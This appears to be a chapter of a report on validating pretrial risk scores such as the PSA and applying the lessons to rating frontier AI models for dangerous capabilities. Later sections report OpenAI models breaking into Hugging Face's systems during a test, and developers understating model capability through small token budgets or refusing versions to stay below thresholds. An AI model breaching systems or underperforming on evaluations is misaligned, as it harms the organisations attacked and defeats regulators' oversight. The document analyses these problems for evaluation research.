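DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues note in *The Public Safety Assessment* that some early parole scores counted race, place of birth or parents' nationality. Scoring reached the pretrial stage in 1961, when the Vera Institute of Justice tried a score in Manhattan that covered jobs and family ties as well as criminal history. Counting jobs and family ties is controversial because it can penalise people for being poor.

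The PSA avoids most of them. The foundation now called Arnold Ventures paid researchers to build it from about 1.5 million cases in about 300 American jurisdictions. Only about half the cases were usable, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Readiness*, because in the others the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete.

The researchers tested hundreds of possible predictors and kept only those with effect sizes at least one standard deviation above the average. They also ruled out anything that needed an interview. They set a stricter test for violence, requiring a predictor to double the probability of a new violent arrest. Of the nine factors on the final list, only age does not come from a criminal or court record.

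Kentucky adopted the PSA first, in July 2013. Dozens of jurisdictions now give it to judges, according to *Triage Score* (2026).

### The points, and one invented defendant

The PSA predicts three outcomes while a defendant awaits trial: missing a court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Each has its own set of whole-number weights, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out:

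| Fact about the defendant | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Current charge is violent | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Current charge is violent, and aged 20 or younger | 0 | 0 | 1 more |
| Another charge was already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past felony conviction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past conviction of either kind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
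| Past violent convictions: one or two / three or more | 0 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 0 |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The software then converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6. For missed hearings, totals of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2 and 3, totals of 3 or 4 become 4, 5 or 6 become 5, and 7 becomes 6. For new arrests, a total of 0 becomes 1, 1 or 2 becomes 2, 3 or 4 becomes 3, 5 or 6 becomes 4, 7 or 8 becomes 5, and 9 to 13 becomes 6. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag, which is "yes" for defendants with at least four of the seven possible points.

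Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for felony assault. The defendant has a shoplifting charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction that led to 30 days in jail, and one missed hearing last year.

For missed hearings, the defendant gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the recent missed hearing. The total of 4 converts to 4 on the scale. For new arrests, the defendant gets two points for age, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction, one for the missed hearing and two for the jail sentence. The total of 9 converts to 6, the highest score. For violence, the defendant gets two points for the current charge, one for the pending charge and one for the conviction. The total of 4 is just enough for the flag, although the defendant has no violent convictions.

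If the prosecutor had dropped the shoplifting charge before the assault arrest, the new-arrest score would have been 4 instead of 6, and there would have been no flag.

The rules for counting convictions can also affect a risk score. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), assessors count convictions by charge, not by case, so two violent charges from one incident count as two violent convictions. Builders of AI scores face similar choices, such as whether to count several versions of a model once or separately.

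Each jurisdiction writes a matrix that turns PSA scores into recommended conditions, but the judge can depart from them. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, a defendant with scores of 4 and 6 falls in the strictest category.

Until April 2023, the county's matrix labelled that category "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions". Officials then relabelled it as the highest level of supervision because they had never intended the PSA to recommend detention. The scores and supervision levels stayed the same (Severson and Ferguson, 2024, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*).

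### Validations in Kentucky and New Mexico

DeMichele and colleagues calculated PSA scores for Kentucky cases from July 2013 to December 2014. They compared the scores with outcomes in the 164,597 cases (68.5%) in which the defendant was released before trial, since nobody can know what the detained defendants would have done if released. The share who missed a hearing rose from 7.5% at a score of 1 to 32.1% at a score of 6, and the share with a new arrest rose from 3.9% to 26.3%. The test was not fully independent, because the foundation that funded the PSA supplied the data and the PSA's developers had coded the predictors.

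*Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Validation Study* (Ferguson, De La Cerda and colleagues, 2021) examined felony cases from Bernalillo County, New Mexico. Severson and Ferguson later extended the data by three years. The two studies' results agree closely, partly because the second study includes the period covered by the first.

Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, then tried to test the PSA across the rest of the state. They received 53,268 cases but could use only 10,872. At least 40.5% of cases lacked a jail release log, and many logs were handwritten or poorly scanned. The usable cases came from the First and Thirteenth Judicial Districts, around Santa Fe and in the counties next to Albuquerque. The report sometimes labels one of these districts the Eleventh or Twelfth, but its tables and the courts it names confirm that they are the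 First and Thirteenth.

| Study | Cases | AUC, missed hearing | AUC, new arrest | AUC, violence scale | AUC, violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 164,597 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | about 0.56 |
| Bernalillo County, 2021 | 10,289 | 0.64 | 0.64 | not available | 0.57 |
| Bernalillo County, 2024 | 22,387 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Two New Mexico districts, 2025 | 10,872 | 0.71 | 0.68 | not available | 0.58 |

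An AUC of 0.65 means that, 65% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. DeMichele and colleagues describe values from 0.64 to 0.70 as "good", while Severson and colleagues describe the same range as "fair", although both cite the same guide.

The Kentucky AUC of 0.66 for violence is for a six-point scale that the software calculates and then reduces to a flag. The table's 0.56 is the AUC of the flag itself, calculated from the numbers of flagged and unflagged people with violent arrests. Ferguson and colleagues quote 0.664 as the flag's AUC, which makes the flag, the only part judges see, look much better than it is.

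AUC also says nothing about how likely each outcome is. The same invented defendant has quite different prospects in the two states:

| PSA result | Outcome | Kentucky | Two New Mexico districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-hearing score of 4 | Missed a hearing | 19.8% | 36.7% |
| New-arrest score of 6 | New arrest | 26.3% | 40.4% |
| Violence flag | New violent arrest | 3.0% | 12.7% |

Part of the reason is that the New Mexico study covers only felony cases, while Kentucky's includes misdemeanours. The PSA ranks people at least as well in New Mexico as in Kentucky, but its calibration differs, so applying Kentucky's percentages in New Mexico would badly underestimate the risk.

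Large samples can also show which predictors are of little use. Being under 23 adds two points to the score for a new arrest, as many as a past jail sentence, but its correlation with new arrests was 0.000 in Kentucky and −0.016 in Bernalillo County. Age might still help distinguish people with equal records, since young people have had less time to build one up. But when Severson and Ferguson fitted a model that included the other predictors, age was still among the least useful. They suggest rescoring it for local use.

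### Why the violence flag is the weakest part

Violence is the rarest of the three outcomes and presumably the one most users of the PSA would most like to prevent. The following table adds Harris County, Texas, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research* and the review by Ferguson and colleagues. The last column is the flag's sensitivity, calculated from the published figures.

| Place | Violent arrest, everyone | Violent arrest, flagged | Violent arrest, unflagged | Share of violent arrests that the flag caught |
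|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 1.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18% |
| Harris County | 4.1% | 10.2% | 3.6% | about 19% |
| Bernalillo County | 4.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 31% |
| Two New Mexico districts | 5.7% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 28% |

Flagged people were two to three times as likely as unflagged people to have a new violent arrest, so the flag is informative. But at least 87% of flagged people had no such arrest, and the flag missed more than two thirds of the people who had one. Its likelihood ratio was between 1.9 and 2.8, compared with 21 for Finley's 1884 tornado warnings.

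One cause is reducing a scale to a yes or no. Among white defendants in Kentucky, the share with a new violent arrest rose steadily from 0.4% at the bottom of the violence scale to 3.5% at the top. The cut-off separates people with similar risks of 2.0% and 2.6%, and groups those at 2.0% with those at 0.4%, a fivefold difference. In Bernalillo County, the reduction to a yes or no alone lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.57.

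The underlying scale is also weak. In Bernalillo County, none of its five predictors had a correlation with violent arrest above 0.06, and the extra point for violent defendants aged 20 or younger had a correlation of 0.012, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Severson and Ferguson also attribute the low AUC to rarity, because a model with few positive cases has less to learn from. But the PSA's developers fixed its weights before Bernalillo County started using it, so the rarity of violence there could not have affected what the model learned. AUC also does not depend on the base rate, so rare violence in Bernalillo makes the estimated AUC less precise but does not push it down. Rarity could have hurt the PSA earlier, when its developers were choosing predictors, and it always lowers the share of flagged people who turn out violent.

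Whether a judge should act on the flag depends on how bad each of the two errors is, as it did for AI models. A flagged defendant in Kentucky has a 3.0% chance of a violent arrest, so detention makes sense only if missing a violent person is at least 32 times as bad as jailing a harmless one. In the two New Mexico districts, the ratio is about 7. These are lower limits, because the calculation assumes that detention prevents all the harm and that jail has no lasting effects.

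In their 2016 study *Forecasting Domestic Violence*, Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes trained an algorithm on more than 28,000 domestic violence cases. They weighted missed dangers much more heavily than false alarms, so the algorithm classified people as good risks only on strong evidence. About 20% of the people whom magistrates released had a new domestic violence arrest within two years, compared with about 10% of the people the algorithm classified as good risks.

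Repeat assaults that injure the victim are rarer, and in 2020 Berk and Sorenson took a different approach to forecasting them in *Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events*. They first fitted a model to police reports of partner violence. A second algorithm then searched for combinations of traits to which that model gave a very high risk, creating a large set of hypothetical offenders. A third sorted these into groups to show what they had in common. This produces far more high-risk profiles to study than the real data contain, but it adds no new outcomes, so every profile reflects the first model's mistakes. The same method could generate hypothetical profiles of dangerous AI models, but with so few real positive cases, the first model would be mostly guesswork.

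### How other instruments compare

The PSA's results are typical of the field. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour*, by Seena Fazel and colleagues (2012), pooled 73 samples, totalling 24,827 people from 13 countries. Instruments designed to predict violence had a median AUC of 0.72. Of the people they rated as moderate or high risk, 41% committed a violent offence, compared with 9% of those rated low risk.

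The 41% can't be fairly compared with the PSA's 3% to 13%, because the studies followed people for about four years on average, and nearly a quarter of them reoffended in some way, while most pretrial periods last only months. Even with the longer follow-up, the instruments were better at identifying people who could safely go free than people who would be violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the instruments should not be the only basis for detaining anyone.

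Ten years later, in *The Predictive Performance of Criminal Risk Assessment Tools Used at Sentencing*, Fazel's group reviewed 36 validation studies of 11 instruments that courts use in sentencing. The studies had 597,665 participants in total. In independent studies of more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Small studies, and those co-written by an instrument's developers, tended to report better results. Most studies did not report calibration or the number of false positives and false negatives.

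These findings come from a field with hundreds of thousands of outcomes. Whoever builds a score for AI models will usually also be the first to test it, and on a very small sample. Fazel's group identified both of these conditions as sources of inflated results, so the AUC the builder reports should be adjusted down substantially.

### Group rates and the individual

A judge sentences or releases one person, but a risk score gives the rate at which a group of similar people reoffended. In *Precision of Actuarial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2007), the psychologists Stephen Hart and David Cooke and the statistician Christine Michie argued that the group's rate gives almost no reliable information about the individual. They calculated margins of error for two well-known instruments with Wilson's interval, a standard formula for proportions. The margins were moderate for groups but enormous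 for individuals, for whom they set the formula's sample size to one.

The same method can be applied to Bernalillo County's flag. Of 3,785 flagged cases, 8.7% led to a new violent arrest, with a 95% interval of 7.8% to 9.6%. Setting the sample size to one widens the interval to 0.2% to 83%. By Hart and colleagues' reasoning, a court that tells a flagged defendant "your risk is about 9%" is claiming more precision than it has.

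Grant Harris and Marnie Rice, who had helped create one of the two instruments, replied that decisions about individuals rest on group rates everywhere. A doctor prescribes a drug because it helped most people in a trial, and an insurer sets a young driver's premium from the accidents of other young drivers. In court, the alternative to a score is a clinician's unaided opinion, which has usually predicted worse. Harris and Rice defended using the scores but did not explain what is wrong with the calculation.

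In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015), the statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid examined the calculation and judged the argument seriously mistaken. Wilson's formula uses the share of successes in a set number of trials. A single trial can only give a share of 0% or 100%, so entering 8.7% with a sample size of one describes an impossible result.

In a fair draw with 100 tickets and one prize, each ticket has exactly a 1% chance of winning, but Hart and colleagues' method would give that chance an interval from about 0% to 80%. The interval is wide no matter how precisely we know the probability, so its width is not evidence against a score.

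Imrey and Dawid are right about the statistics, but Hart and colleagues were reacting to a real problem. Some flagged defendants have four points and others have seven, and they differ in many ways that the PSA leaves out. A better-informed forecaster might give one a 2% risk and another a 30% risk. A narrow interval around the group average doesn't show that spread, and measuring it takes more predictors, not a smaller sample size.

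A risk score describes a group, and it is easier to find out whether an individual AI model has a dangerous capability than whether an individual defendant will commit a crime. The defendant's conduct depends partly on things that have not happened yet, so no examination today can settle the question. An AI model either has a capability or lacks it when the regulator scores it, and specialists can test for it. The regulator can therefore use a score of 9% to decide whether to examine a model more closely.

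### Fairness when base rates differ

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, using records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica called the score biased. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the data and concluded that it was not, because Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

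Both sets of calculations were sound. They used different definitions of fairness, and the mathematics does not allow a score to meet both. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, published in 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova showed why with a formula that follows from counting people. The number of correct flags in a group is its size times its base rate times the sensitivity. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV) / PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value, gives the number of false flags. Dividing by the number of negative cases gives the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless people whom the score flags:

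false positive rate = (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × sensitivity

If two groups have different base rates but the same predictive value and the same sensitivity, the false positive rate will be higher in the group with the higher base rate, so its harmless members will be more likely to be flagged.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result for scores with any number of levels. They set three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those exceptions is nearly true.

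The PSA's violence flag illustrates the conflict with real numbers. The rates below come from the Kentucky counts that DeMichele and colleagues published:

| Kentucky defendants | Base rate of violent arrest | Flagged people with a violent arrest | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.8% | 3.6% | 19% | 9.4% |
| White | 1.0% | 2.8% | 17% | 5.9% |

Among defendants with no later violent arrest, Black defendants were 1.6 times as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. But flagged Black defendants had a later violent arrest slightly more often than flagged white defendants, so the flag did not exaggerate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'. Making the flag equally predictive for both groups would widen the gap in false positive rates. If the flag had the same predictive value and sensitivity for Black defendants as for white defendants,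 the formula would give a false positive rate of about 11% for Black defendants.

Neither definition is obviously right. Judges need a score to mean the same thing for everybody, or they would have to interpret it differently by race. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about the chance of being wrongly flagged. But a group's false positive rate can change without any change in how the score treats people. If police booked many more low-risk white people and the score flagged none of them, the false positive rate for white defendants would fall, even though every existing defendant's score stayed the same.

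The PSA also has problems that are not mathematically inevitable. Among Kentucky defendants with the lowest missed-hearing score, 11.4% of Black defendants missed a hearing, against 6.7% of white defendants, so the score understated the risk for Black defendants. For new arrests, a score of 3 overstated the risk for Black defendants, since police arrested 8.9% of Black defendants with that score and 11.4% of white defendants. In Bernalillo County, the violence flag had an AUC of 0.53 for Black defendants, with an interval that included 0.5, the value expected by chance. Adjusting the weights or the cut-offs could reduce such errors.

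The same conflict would arise if a regulator scored AI models. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of leading companies' models and 2% of start-ups' models have a dangerous capability. Suppose also that in both groups the score flags 80% of the models with the capability, and half of the flagged models have it. The score would then flag 20% of the leading companies' harmless models but only 1.6% of the start-ups'. The leading companies could fairly complain that they face far more needless testing, and the regulator could fairly answer that a flagged model is equally likely to have the capability whoever built it.

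### Arrests and crimes

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* defines a "new arrest" as any arrest while the defendant awaits trial, including one by citation or summons. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because some innocent people are arrested and many offenders are not. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, residents there are arrested more often for the same behaviour. Those arrests count against them twice, because researchers use arrests as the outcome when they choose and test predictors, and any that lead to charges or convictions become predictors in the residents' later scores.

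A score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate one group's offending, which undermines the usual defence in the fairness dispute. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) studied this problem using arrest records from Harris County for 1992 to 2012. The researchers calculated four risk scores from the records, including two from the PSA. They estimated how many offences never led to an arrest and added them to the records. The gap between Black and white people's scores was wider when the researchers compared people with similar estimated offending instead of similar arrest records.

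Counting only recent criminal history might improve risk scores. In a 2023 study that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research summarises, DeMichele and others limited the PSA's criminal history items to the most recent one to ten years. Fewer Black people scored as high risk, and the new-arrest scale predicted just as well.

Arrests also cover offences of very different seriousness. In Bernalillo County, about 30% of the people with the highest new-arrest score were arrested again, but only 18% were arrested for a felony. A score for AI models would have the same problem if it counted help with minor fraud and help with a biological weapon as the same outcome.

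Errors in the records matter most for the rarest outcome. When Severson and colleagues checked the New Mexico courts' data against their own searches, the two disagreed about violent arrests in 4.3% of cases, while only 5.7% of people had a violent arrest. Random errors on that scale would make any score look worse than it is, and may account for some of the flag's poor AUC.

A rule change can change a measured outcome even when people behave as before. In March 2022 the New Mexico Supreme Court ordered regular status hearings for defendants who were not in custody. Cases in Bernalillo County included 21 such hearings from 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 in 2022 and 2023. The share of defendants who missed a hearing rose from 19.7% before the pandemic to 33.5% after it. Severson and Ferguson think the extra hearings were probably the main cause, because defendants had more hearings to miss.

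Full evaluations of AI models have a version of the policing problem. If specialists spend more effort on models with high scores, they will elicit more dangerous capabilities from them than from equally capable low-scoring models. The score would then appear to predict danger partly because it had determined how hard specialists looked. To avoid this, specialists would have to test some low-scoring models just as hard, without knowing the scores.

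## Why feedback on AI scores is scarce

The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a score used by courts, changed it about a year after Kentucky adopted it, as DeMichele and colleagues note. Courts regularly produce outcomes, and this feedback lets developers correct a score. Developers of AI scores get far fewer outcomes, and several mechanisms distort the ones they do get.

### Courts and AI evaluators compared

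The court figures below come from Kentucky and from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), which covers New York City arrests between 2008 and 2013. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations and could not rule out that another 22 had also passed that threshold.

| | Courts | AI evaluators |
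|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 164,597 released defendants in Kentucky, about 408,000 in New York | 33 to 55 large models |
| Positive cases | In Kentucky, 24,293 missed hearings, 17,512 new arrests, and 1,826 new arrests for violence | At least seven OpenAI models at High or above in cyber, three of them Critical |
| Time until the outcome is known | Usually months | Weeks for a cyber evaluation, months for a laboratory trial, years or never for harm |
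| Independence of cases | High, though some people appear more than once | Low, because developers reuse data, methods and whole models |
| Stability of the population | Changes slowly | Changes every few months |
| Who controls the predictors | Police, prosecutors and courts | The developer |

The rule of ten positives per predictor allows more than 180 predictors for Kentucky's violent arrests alone, but none for the three Critical models.

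The AI column also overstates how much evidence there is. When the outcomes of n cases correlate with each other at ρ, they provide about as much information for estimating an average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent cases. If the outcomes of the seven OpenAI models correlated at 0.8, an invented figure, they would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent models. Epoch AI partly accounts for this by counting DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

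More large AI models are coming, but each one adds feedback on the scores only if somebody finds out whether it is dangerous. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have missed a hearing. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this gap. The labels, meaning the known outcomes, are selective because earlier human decisions determined which ones exist. A judge may also set bail that one defendant can pay and another cannot, so only the first one's behaviour after release enters the data (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

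Missing feedback hides one kind of error more than the other. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls testing software for approving small loans. If the software rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, the repayment records showed which was right, but if it approved someone the officer had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

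Researchers studying courts can partly get round this because some judges are stricter than others. In New York, cases go to whichever judge is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can look at people whom a lenient judge released and a stricter judge would have detained. Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges detained 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and cut missed hearings by 18.7%. Detaining people in order of an algorithm's predicted risk could have achieved the same cut with only 6.3 points more detention.

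Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, so outcomes are available even at the top of the scale. Of those released, 56.3% missed a hearing.

Bail researchers can compare strict and lenient judges because defendants get whichever judge is on duty, but AI models aren't assigned to assessors this way. OpenAI's specialists assess OpenAI's models and Google DeepMind's assess Google DeepMind's, so differences in strictness between the companies are mixed up with differences between their models. The usual statistical corrections also assume that every case had some chance of having its outcome observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption fails when a whole class of cases is never released, such as offenders who are ineligible for bail. It also fails for a model at the Critical level,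 because its developer's own rules forbid releasing it without safeguards.

If the outcome is the result of a full evaluation, the missing cases are models with low scores. Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), first checks the company's most advanced models for leading indicators of dangerous capabilities, then uses a deeper assessment to establish the risk level. Models that look harmless in the first check may never get the deeper assessment.

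Suppose a regulator scores 100 models, sends the 20 with the highest scores to specialists, and learns that 6 are positive (invented figures). The regulator knows that the positive predictive value is 30%. Sensitivity appears to be 100%, because every known positive had a high score. But if 2% of the 80 untested models are also positive, sensitivity is 79%, and if 10% are, it is 43%. The regulator cannot tell these possibilities apart without testing some of the 80.

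The 2018 paper suggests using expert judgment to fill gaps where experts consistently agree. This is reasonable for a small, old model that every specialist would dismiss as a danger, but riskier for a model with modest benchmark results and unusual training data, because the specialists might all make the same mistake.

Even tested models can lack an outcome to check their scores against. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (late 2025) compared developers' testing and found that one developer reported results on four biology and chemistry benchmarks but gave no classification under a safety framework.

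### Safeguards that remove the evidence

When the predicted outcome is real-world harm, acting on an accurate score can remove the evidence that it was accurate. If a high score leads to safeguards that prevent the harm, the score will look like a false alarm.

To see how much evidence this removes, suppose a score has flagged ten models. If the score is good, each flagged model has a 30% chance of contributing to a serious incident within a year when it has no safeguards. If the score is poor, the chance is 3%. Suppose the year passes without an incident:

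| | Chance of a quiet year if the score is good | Chance if it is poor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2.8% | 74% | 26 |
| Safeguards that prevent 90% of incidents | 74% | 97% | 1.3 |

*Invented data.*

A year without incidents would be strong evidence that the score is poor if there were no safeguards, but safeguards make it very weak evidence. Critics can cite such a year as a sign that the flags are needless, while supporters can credit the safeguards.

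The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* reports, for example, that Anthropic's strongest public model, Fable, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic considers safer for them. If nobody uses Fable to make a weapon, that will therefore be weak evidence of what Fable could have done. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI likewise restricted network and tool access for its most capable models while it was still unsure about Astra.

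Prevention can also make a useful predictor look worthless. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an example from criminology in which young offenders are riskier, but judges send all of them to a programme that greatly reduces their risk. An analyst would then find almost no link between age and reoffending. A similar effect might contribute to the near-zero correlations between youth and new arrests in the PSA studies, though those studies did not test for it. An analyst in 2028 might likewise find that AI models with high hacking scores caused no more incidents than others and drop the predictor, even though the reason was that developers had guarded those models better.

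### Each generation is a new population

Courts can reuse old outcomes because defendants in one year resemble those from a few years earlier. In Bernalillo County, the AUC for predicting new arrests was 0.64 in both the first study and the later one, which added three more years of data.

AI models change much faster. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that the best models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. Success on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. If a rule gives a point for solving half of a hacking benchmark, one or two models might have earned that point in 2023, and almost every new model from a leading company could earn it by 2026. The outcomes collected in 2023 would still be correct, but they would describe a kind of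 model that developers no longer make.

Slow trial outcomes make this worse. The laboratory trial with 153 participants tested mid-2025 models, so by late 2026 its result was about models more than a year old. If releases continued at the pace of OpenAI's two Astra releases that autumn, two or three more would come out during a six-month trial. Feedback on a score that predicts such trials therefore always concerns earlier models, and the score's makers have to assume that the relationship between predictors and outcome still holds for newer ones.

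### Developers can move the predictors

An AI developer has a great deal of control over its model's score. In criminal risk assessment, the defendant has the most to gain from a low score but almost no control over it, because a defendant cannot delete a conviction or a missed hearing. A prosecutor can change the score by dropping a charge.

The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is the simplest case. A developer that wants to stay under 10^25 operations can stop training at 9 × 10^24 and make up the difference with better data or methods. Anthropic has argued for a stricter threshold, but if the threshold did change another developer's behaviour, outsiders would find it hard to notice.

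When developers do not disclose compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark results. On models whose compute was known, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 10^25 could easily have taken 4.5 × 10^24 or 2.2 × 10^25. Errors that large would hide a cluster of models just below the threshold. The method also undermines a score that includes both compute and benchmarks, because for these models the compute estimate adds no information beyond the benchmark results.

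Benchmark results are even easier to lower. A developer can understate a model's ability without making any false statement by testing it with a small token budget or using a version that often refuses. Other changes lower the score by making the model less dangerous. Leaving biological data out of training may reduce a model's virology score because the model knows less virology, which is what a regulator would want.

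After either kind of change, a score's past record is no longer a reliable guide to how dangerous a model is. Suppose that, before a rule took effect, 1% of models with a low hacking score turned out to be dangerous. Once a low score means less regulation, some developers of dangerous models will find a way to get one, and the 1% figure no longer applies. The makers of the score would learn this only from full evaluations of low-scoring models, which are the evaluations most likely to be missing.

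### Can experts learn from so little?

Since outcomes are scarce, most schemes for scoring AI models and tools rely on experts. Whether those experts have learned from experience depends on conditions that Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Klein had spent his career studying impressive experts, such as fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent his studying errors of judgment. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

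They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment offers valid cues (signs reliably linked to the outcome) and they have enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions, and could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions that can be specified.

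Valid cues probably exist for cyber capabilities. Astra's hacking results were far ahead of Sol's before OpenAI's verdict, and an exploit either works or does not. The cues are weaker in biology, because results on written tests may not carry over to the laboratory.

Both fields offer little opportunity to learn. OpenAI's three Critical models appeared within about three months, and nobody has seen enough cases to learn which early signs preceded them. For biological attacks, experts have had no chance to compare their ratings of AI models with a real outcome.

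Expert scorers can still be good at part of the job. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. A security specialist who has read hundreds of test transcripts can probably tell a real attack from one the model remembered, because they can check each judgment within hours. That skill does not carry over to predicting from compute and benchmarks whether next year's model will be Critical.

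Experts' confidence is not a reliable guide to which parts of their work they do well. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would do. Feedback from the training school indicated that his assessments had almost no validity, but his certainty did not fade. Kahneman and Klein add that evidence that is both redundant and flimsy tends to make people overconfident. Ten overlapping benchmarks that all support the same conclusion are evidence of this kind.

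Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease and made the hunches come true. Specialists risk a milder version of this mistake if they test the models they suspect most thoroughly. Testing does not give a model its abilities, but more thorough testing is more likely to find them, which can make the specialists' suspicions look more accurate than they are.

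### The feedback that exists by late 2026

Full evaluations provide the most feedback and are the only regular source of negative cases. But CSIS notes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. The problem is greatest in biology. Steph Guerra of RAND told the Irish Times that testers cannot test biology "end to end", because they cannot test someone building a bioweapon. A score that agrees perfectly with full evaluations could therefore be wrong about the real danger.

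Misuse reports give evidence closer to actual harm. The Irish Times also describes University of Cambridge research, published in July 2026, which found that the militant group Boko Haram used tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat and weapons engineering. The study is good evidence that misuse happens, but it is a weak test of a score because the list includes most of the best-known chatbots and so hardly separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Reports from developers also miss activity on models that people download and run themselves, because nobody can search it the way Anthropic can search activity on its own service.

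Incidents are the rarest source of feedback. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI shared early findings partly to "help calibrate on what models are now capable of", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) also said the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its account, and that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were working on an independent assessment of the models' behaviour.

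One such case can expose a bad score. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models involved, so a score that had placed it in the lowest category would clearly have been wrong. Investigators can then ask which predictor was misleading or missing. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the incident is better evidence about capability than about the risk from the version that customers use.

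Incidents alone cannot show that a score is good. Suppose five models cause incidents in a year and a score had flagged all five. A rule that flagged every model would have done equally well. Telling the score from this rule requires knowing how many flagged models were harmless, but incidents do not reveal harmless models, or dangerous ones that nobody has misused or tested in the right way. Collecting incidents can therefore give a rough idea of a score's sensitivity to the kinds of danger that come to light, but not its specificity, its positive predictive value or the base rate.

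Those need negative cases, and OpenAI's newest flagship models no longer provide any for the High thresholds in biology and cybersecurity. The remaining negative cases are among older, smaller and less prominent models, which specialists have the least reason to test.

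## Testing a score with few known outcomes

The makers of an AI score cannot wait for hundreds of outcomes, but some tests of a score need no outcomes at all. Whether a score is good is really five questions, and they need very different amounts of data:

| Question | Data needed | Possible for AI now? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: do two scorers give the same model the same score? | Two sets of scores for the same models | Yes |
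| Stability: does the ranking survive a change of weights? | The predictors alone | Yes |
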